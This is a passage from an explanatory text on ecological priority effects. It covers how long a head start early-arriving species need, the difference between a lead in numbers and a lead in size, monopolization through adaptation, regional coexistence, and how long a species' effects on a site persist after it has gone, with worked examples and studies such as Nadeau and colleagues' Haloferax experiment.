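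The count of experiments helps only a little in choosing between these explanations, because Schröder and colleagues did not sort experiments by preemption and modification. Two of the five conclusive tests of competition found alternative stable states, as did seven of the eight conclusive tests of feeding relationships between populations, although two of those seven used the same yeast culture. Many of the feeding relationships involve neither mechanism in a simple form. Off South Africa, for instance, rock lobsters eat whelks around one island, but around another, 4 kilometres away, whelks are so numerous that they attack and eat any lobsters that arrive. The whelks keep lobsters out by killing them, even though the site has food and suitable conditions for lobsters.

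One of the two positive competition tests suggests that preemption can sometimes be enough. Researchers grew floating duckweed and a submerged waterweed together in 8-litre containers. The starting proportions varied, and over 57 days the containers diverged towards one plant or the other. Floating plants shade the plants below them, and submerged plants can take up nutrients before floating plants get them. If those effects caused the divergence, each plant excluded the other by depleting a resource, as in Tilman's theory of two essential resources. The same competition occurs in ditches and ponds, where it is easy to see because the two plants look so different.

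To find out how often each mechanism produces lasting states, researchers would have to choose pairs of species before knowing whether they form contrasting communities, and include pairs that look alike. They could then introduce each species in small numbers where the other is established and measure which resources and conditions the residents had changed. Until researchers do this outdoors for many pairs, theory gives a better reason than the field record to expect modification to last longer than preemption.

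## How long a head start must be, and what ends it

In his 2015 review, Fukami set two requirements for arrival history to shape a community. The regional pool must contain species that can exert priority effects on one another, and early arrivers must grow fast enough to preempt or modify niches before the others come. Whether a head start is long enough therefore depends on how fast the early species grow relative to how soon the others arrive, not just on the number of days, so a week is a long head start for yeast in a flower but a negligible one for trees in a forest.

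Few experiments have measured how long the lead has to be. Of the 222 studies in Zou and Rudolf's review that treated arrival time as an experimental factor, only 58 tried a range of intervals. The others used simpler comparisons, such as early, late and simultaneous arrival, which can show that order matters but not how much of a lead is enough.

### Counting the lead in doublings

In the Lotka–Volterra example, both species grow at a rate of 1 per week when rare, each reaches a density of 1 when alone, and species 1 holds the site only if it outnumbers species 2 by more than 2.5 to 1. If the two arrive in equally small groups, species 1 has to multiply 2.5-fold before species 2 appears. That takes log2(2.5), or about 1.3, doublings of 4.9 days each, so species 1 needs a head start of about 6.4 days. By the same estimate, bacteria that double every hour would need about 80 minutes, and shrubs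 that double every ten years would need about 13 years.

Species 2 needs no lead at all. It can arrive up to 6.4 days late and still take the site.

Larger groups of latecomers are harder to keep out. If species 2 arrives in a group 100 times the size of species 1's founding group, species 1 must already have multiplied 250-fold to keep it out, which takes about eight doublings. The table assumes that species 1 starts at a density of 0.001.

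| Density of species 2 on arrival | Density species 1 must exceed | Doublings needed | Weeks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0025 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| 0.39 | 0.975 | 9.9 | 10.6 |
| Above 0.4 | More than 1 | Impossible | No lead is long enough |

The last doublings take longest because growth slows as the site fills. Species 1 stops increasing at its carrying capacity, a density of 1. A group of species 2 larger than 40 percent of that capacity will take over however long species 1 has been there.

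The latecomers have to arrive together to do this. Five groups of species 2, each with a density of 0.1, would take over the site if they arrived on the same day, but if they arrived ten weeks apart, each group would dwindle before the next one came.

### Growth compared with the rate of arrival

Arrival times also vary by chance. Suppose species 1 has just reached the site, and equally small groups of species 2 arrive at random, on average once a week. The chance that none arrives during the 6.4 days species 1 needs is 40 percent. If both species grew twice as fast, species 1 would need a lead of only 3.2 days and would have a 63 percent chance of getting it. If both grew half as fast, the chance would fall to 16 percent. Doubling the average gap between arrivals has the same effect on this chance as doubling the growth rates.

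Fukami's review links this condition to patch size, productivity and environmental variability. Small patches fill sooner. Ten individuals need about 7 doublings to fill a site with room for 1,000, and about 13 for one with room for 100,000. Chance also matters more in small populations. *Eco-Evolutionary Buffering* (Wittmann and Fukami, 2018) discusses a model by Orrock and Watling in which larger local communities made takeovers by the better competitor more predictable. But latecomers can swamp a small patch more easily. A group of 50 is half the capacity of a site for 100, but only 5 percent of that of a site for 1,000.

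The effect of productivity is harder to predict. More food lets the early arriver multiply faster, but it can also weaken each individual's effect on its competitors. In Jonathan Chase's 2010 study of experimental ponds, communities differed more from pond to pond where nutrients were plentiful. This is consistent with arrival order mattering more in productive places, although Chase attributed the difference to chance in general, which includes more than arrival order. In *Resource limitation alters effects of phenological shifts on inter-specific competition*, Rudolf and McCrory (2018) varied the arrival time and food supply of two competing tadpole species. Delaying one species could reverse which of the two dominated, and the food supply changed the effect of the delay.

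A variable environment can make a head start useless. If a cold spell stops growth for six days of the 6.4-day head start, species 1 gains almost nothing from arriving first. Changing conditions may also favour the latecomer part of the time. Tucker and Fukami (2014) introduced nectar microbes one after another at constant and variable temperatures. Several species coexisted when the temperature varied, but not when it stayed constant.

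### A lead in numbers and a lead in size

In these calculations the early arriver gains only by multiplying, so the priority effect is frequency-dependent in Zou and Rudolf's terms. Such an effect usually requires a head start of more than one generation, so that the early arriver has time to reproduce. A trait-dependent effect, such as an advantage in height, can arise within a single generation.

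Many experiments lasted one generation or less, which gave early arrivers little chance to build a lead in numbers, and researchers often kept starting densities the same in every treatment. These experiments could therefore detect little besides trait-dependent effects. They mostly measured the advantage of being larger, more aggressive or further developed.

Dragonfly and damselfly larvae that hatch early may grow large enough to eat those that hatch later. Young (2017) notes that an initial difference in size can widen, even between members of one species, perhaps because larger individuals get better access to scarce resources. When seeds of different species reach the soil together, one species can still gain a head start by germinating sooner.

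To see how a trait-dependent lead affects the outcome, take two annual plants that coexist when they emerge together, with a12 = 0.6, a21 = 0.5 and self-limitation of 1. Suppose that each day by which species 1 emerges earlier raises its effect on species 2 by 0.05 and lowers species 2's effect on it by 0.03. If the lead is the same every year, the populations settle at these densities:

| Lead of species 1 | a12 | a21 | Density of species 1 | Density of species 2 |
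|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 5 days | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 10 days | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Species 2 becomes steadily scarcer as the lead in emergence time grows, and at ten days it disappears whatever its starting numbers. With a lead in numbers, the winner changes abruptly at the threshold ratio. A lead in numbers also passes to the next generation, whereas a lead in size has to arise again each season. If the plants went back to emerging together, the coefficients would return to 0.6 and 0.5, and species 2 could invade again.

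A head start of years and a head start within each year can operate at once. Zou and Rudolf adapted Ke and Letten's model of competition for one resource to species with an annual cycle. When feeding rates were fixed, a species that established itself enough years before its competitor won, whether it emerged early or late each year. When the first species to emerge each year also fed faster, a species with a lead of several years could still lose if it emerged late each season.

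According to Zou and Rudolf, restoring damaged vegetation where an unwanted species prevails through its numbers may require changing the relative numbers, for example by removing residents and adding many individuals of the desired species. Where timing decides the outcome, practitioners may need to change the timing itself. They already plant desirable species that are hard to establish early, and a two-week lead has sometimes been enough to increase such a species' share of the community (Stuble 2020). A larger share soon after planting does not show that the species will keep it.

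Either kind of lead can work through niche preemption. Fish that settle first on a reef may keep a nesting site by changing their behaviour to defend it, while a bacterial strain on the freshwater polyp *Hydra* can become dominant because it started with more cells. Niche modification can also involve both kinds of lead. Acid from early nectar bacteria slows the growth of late-arriving yeast, and over more generations it can help the bacteria multiply, giving them a lead in numbers as well.

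### Adapting before competitors arrive

A lead of many generations gives the early arriver time to evolve adaptations to the site. If these let it resist competitors that would otherwise have established themselves, ecologists call the result monopolization.

Urban and De Meester (2009), in *Community monopolization*, simulated this with two species that were equal at the start. The species lived in two patches with an environmental value of 0.4 and could colonise an empty third patch with a value of 0.6. Each patch had 1,000 places. Each individual had a trait, calculated as the average of 20 genes with values of 0 or 1, and survived better the more closely that trait matched the patch's environmental value. Adapting fully to the new patch therefore meant going from eight ones to twelve.

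Without evolution, the first species to arrive usually dominated the new patch, but the effect was weak and the winner varied from run to run. When both species could evolve, a lead of only five to ten time steps was enough for the first arrival to dominate. A favourable mutation enlarged its population, and the larger population produced further mutations and left less room for the latecomer. When only one species could evolve, it won even if it arrived 200 time steps after the other, because the poorly adapted residents never filled the patch.

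Several things can prevent monopolization. In the same model, very frequent dispersal kept bringing in genes suited to the old patches. The species that dispersed best arrived first but could not adapt, so the poorer disperser took the new patch. In one simulation in *Gene Networks and Metacommunities*, the first species to arrive adapted quickly and became numerous, but a later species that adapted more slowly but more accurately overtook it. Urban and De Meester also discuss a 2008 model by Loeuille and Leibold in which the environment kept changing. The residents adapted too slowly to keep up, and species already suited to the new conditions usually replaced them.

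In *Adaptation reduces competitive dominance and alters community assembly*, Nadeau, Farkas and colleagues (2021) tested monopolization with two single-celled archaea that live in very salty water, *Haloferax mediterranei* and *Haloferax volcanii*. *H. mediterranei* is the stronger competitor. When the two started in equal numbers at 48 °C, it made up 88 percent of the culture after 48 hours.

The researchers kept some populations of *H. volcanii* at a comfortable 42 °C for 135 days and gradually warmed others to 48 °C. At 48 °C, the warmed populations reached a maximum density about 20 percent higher than the others. The team then grew each kind with *H. mediterranei* at 48 °C, starting with ten times as many *H. volcanii* to represent early arrival. Against unadapted *H. volcanii*, the share of *H. mediterranei* after 48 hours was 45 percent lower than when the two species started in equal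 numbers. Against adapted populations, it fell by a further 36 percent, a total reduction of 63 percent.

These figures do not show exclusion, because *H. mediterranei* was gaining on *H. volcanii* in both cases. It began as one cell in eleven and ended as roughly half of the culture with unadapted residents and a third with adapted ones. Against unadapted residents, its ratio to *H. volcanii* rose about ninefold, which is no less than the sevenfold rise from an equal start. Those residents had not slowed the latecomer, but still had part of their initial lead in numbers. Against adapted residents the ratio rose only about fivefold, so adaptation slowed the latecomer. Nadeau and colleagues acknowledge that *H. mediterranei* might eventually have excluded its competitor. They did not test adapted *H. volcanii* from equal starting numbers, which would have separated the effect of adaptation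 from that of the lead.

The time needed to adapt is uncertain too. Nadeau and colleagues estimate that the 135 days covered about 135 generations if they count growth between transfers, but as many as 1,620 if the cells divided every two hours. An annual plant would take more than a century to go through even the lower number.

In *Local adaptation of a bacterium is as important as its presence*, Gómez and colleagues (2016) found that a few weeks of adaptation by one strain of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* influenced the later structure of a compost community as much as the strain's presence did. The adaptation had no significant effect on measures of diversity. According to Stanford University's *Evolutionary dynamics*, a summary of Fukami's research, evolutionary priority effects are particularly strong when immigrants are poorly adapted to their new habitat. Such immigrants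 have the most to gain from time alone at a site. Early immigrants can also evolve to modify the habitat in ways that affect later ones.

### From one site to a region

Local exclusion can eventually eliminate the species pool it depends on. If every site receives colonists in proportion to their numbers in the region, the more common species will more often have the majority at a newly cleared site. It therefore wins more sites, sends out more colonists and becomes even more common.

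Suppose three individuals, drawn at random from a regional population of two species, colonise each empty site. The species in the majority takes over the site, and disturbance clears all the sites before the next round. A species with 60 percent of the regional population takes 65 percent of the sites in the first round and more than 99 percent by the sixth. Priority effects make neighbouring sites differ for a time, but the region ends up with one species unless something protects the other.

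Immigrants from outside the region could keep both species in it, and so could refuges. Wittmann and Fukami describe a 2004 model by Shurin and colleagues in which two species compete for two essential resources. Arrival order decides the winner where the resources are in balance, but at sites with a large excess of one resource, the same species always wins, whichever arrives first. Each species has some of these refuges, and its colonists keep spreading from them to the balanced sites.

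Wittmann and Fukami propose that rapid evolution can also protect the rarer species. In their model, each species harms the other directly, for instance with a toxin, and has a sensitive and a resistant type. When the other species makes up a fraction q of the patch, the sensitive type has fitness 1 − 0.5q and the resistant type has fitness 1 − 0.05 − 0.01q. Resistance itself lowers fitness by 5 percent but removes nearly all the harm from the other species.

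When one species becomes common across the region, most of its members never meet the other, so resistance lowers their fitness without benefit and the sensitive type spreads. If one resistant individual of the rare species then enters a patch with five sensitive residents, its fitness is 0.94, because resistance reduces its fitness but it suffers little harm. The residents' fitness is 1 − 0.5/6, or about 0.92, so the rare species increases and begins to recover across the region.

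This works only in small patches. In a patch of 12, the newcomer's fitness is still 0.94, but it harms each of its 11 neighbours so little that their fitness is 0.96. With these values, an extremely rare species can recover only if patches hold eight individuals or fewer. Limited dispersal makes coexistence possible under a wider range of conditions. In some simulations with limited dispersal, both species persisted in the region even though whichever species was in the minority in a patch still tended to decline there. The model shows how local exclusion and regional coexistence could occur together, but its requirements are narrow, and nobody has shown how often natural communities meet them.

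Evolution can reduce regional differences as well as preserve them. In a model by Leibold (2019), early colonists adapt fast enough to keep better-suited species out of their patches. When this happens repeatedly, the species come to occupy the same range of habitats across the region, though the residents of each patch are still closely adapted to it. Under other conditions, one evolving species takes over everywhere. In the simulations in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedbacks and the Maintenance of Metacommunity Diversity in a Changing Environment*, whether one species took over depended on how fast the environment changed.

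### After the early arriver has gone

An early arriver may die of old age, disease or disturbance, or people may remove it. How soon a latecomer can then establish itself depends on which resources the early arriver used and which conditions it altered. Space and light usually become available at once, as space did on Sutherland's tiles. Nutrients return as fast as they are resupplied, and each altered condition fades at its own rate.

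In the earlier example of two species living on one nutrient, species B held the resource at 1, and species A needed more than 2 to grow. Suppose water with a resource level of 10 flows through the site and replaces a tenth of the contents per day. Once B has gone, the resource rises as

R = 10 − 9e^(−0.1t),

where t is the time in days. It passes 2 after about 1.2 days. If the flow were ten times slower, A would have to wait 12 days.

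Suppose the early arriver has left a toxin at eight times the level the latecomer can tolerate, and half of it breaks down every five days. The level must halve three times, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1, so the toxin keeps the latecomer out for 15 days. With a half-life of 50 days, it would keep the latecomer out for 150 days.

A change in conditions does not always outlast a shortage. If A needed a resource level of 9 instead of 2, it would have to wait 22 days at the faster flow, a week longer than for the toxin with the five-day half-life. Some changes fade very quickly. Wittmann and Fukami assume in their model that nothing carries over from one generation to the next, as with toxins that rapidly decay or diffuse. Other changes can last for years, as in the Arctic salt marsh that geese stripped.

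A lasting change can also help the early arriver's species to return. If the toxin does not harm that species, it can recolonise the site during the 15 days in which the latecomer cannot. If its seeds or larvae arrive at random, once every ten days on average, the chance that some arrive in time is 78 percent, compared with 11 percent during a shortage that lasts 1.2 days. The species needs a nearby source of colonists and must be able to withstand the change it made, which *Paenibacillus* could not do when it died in its own acid.
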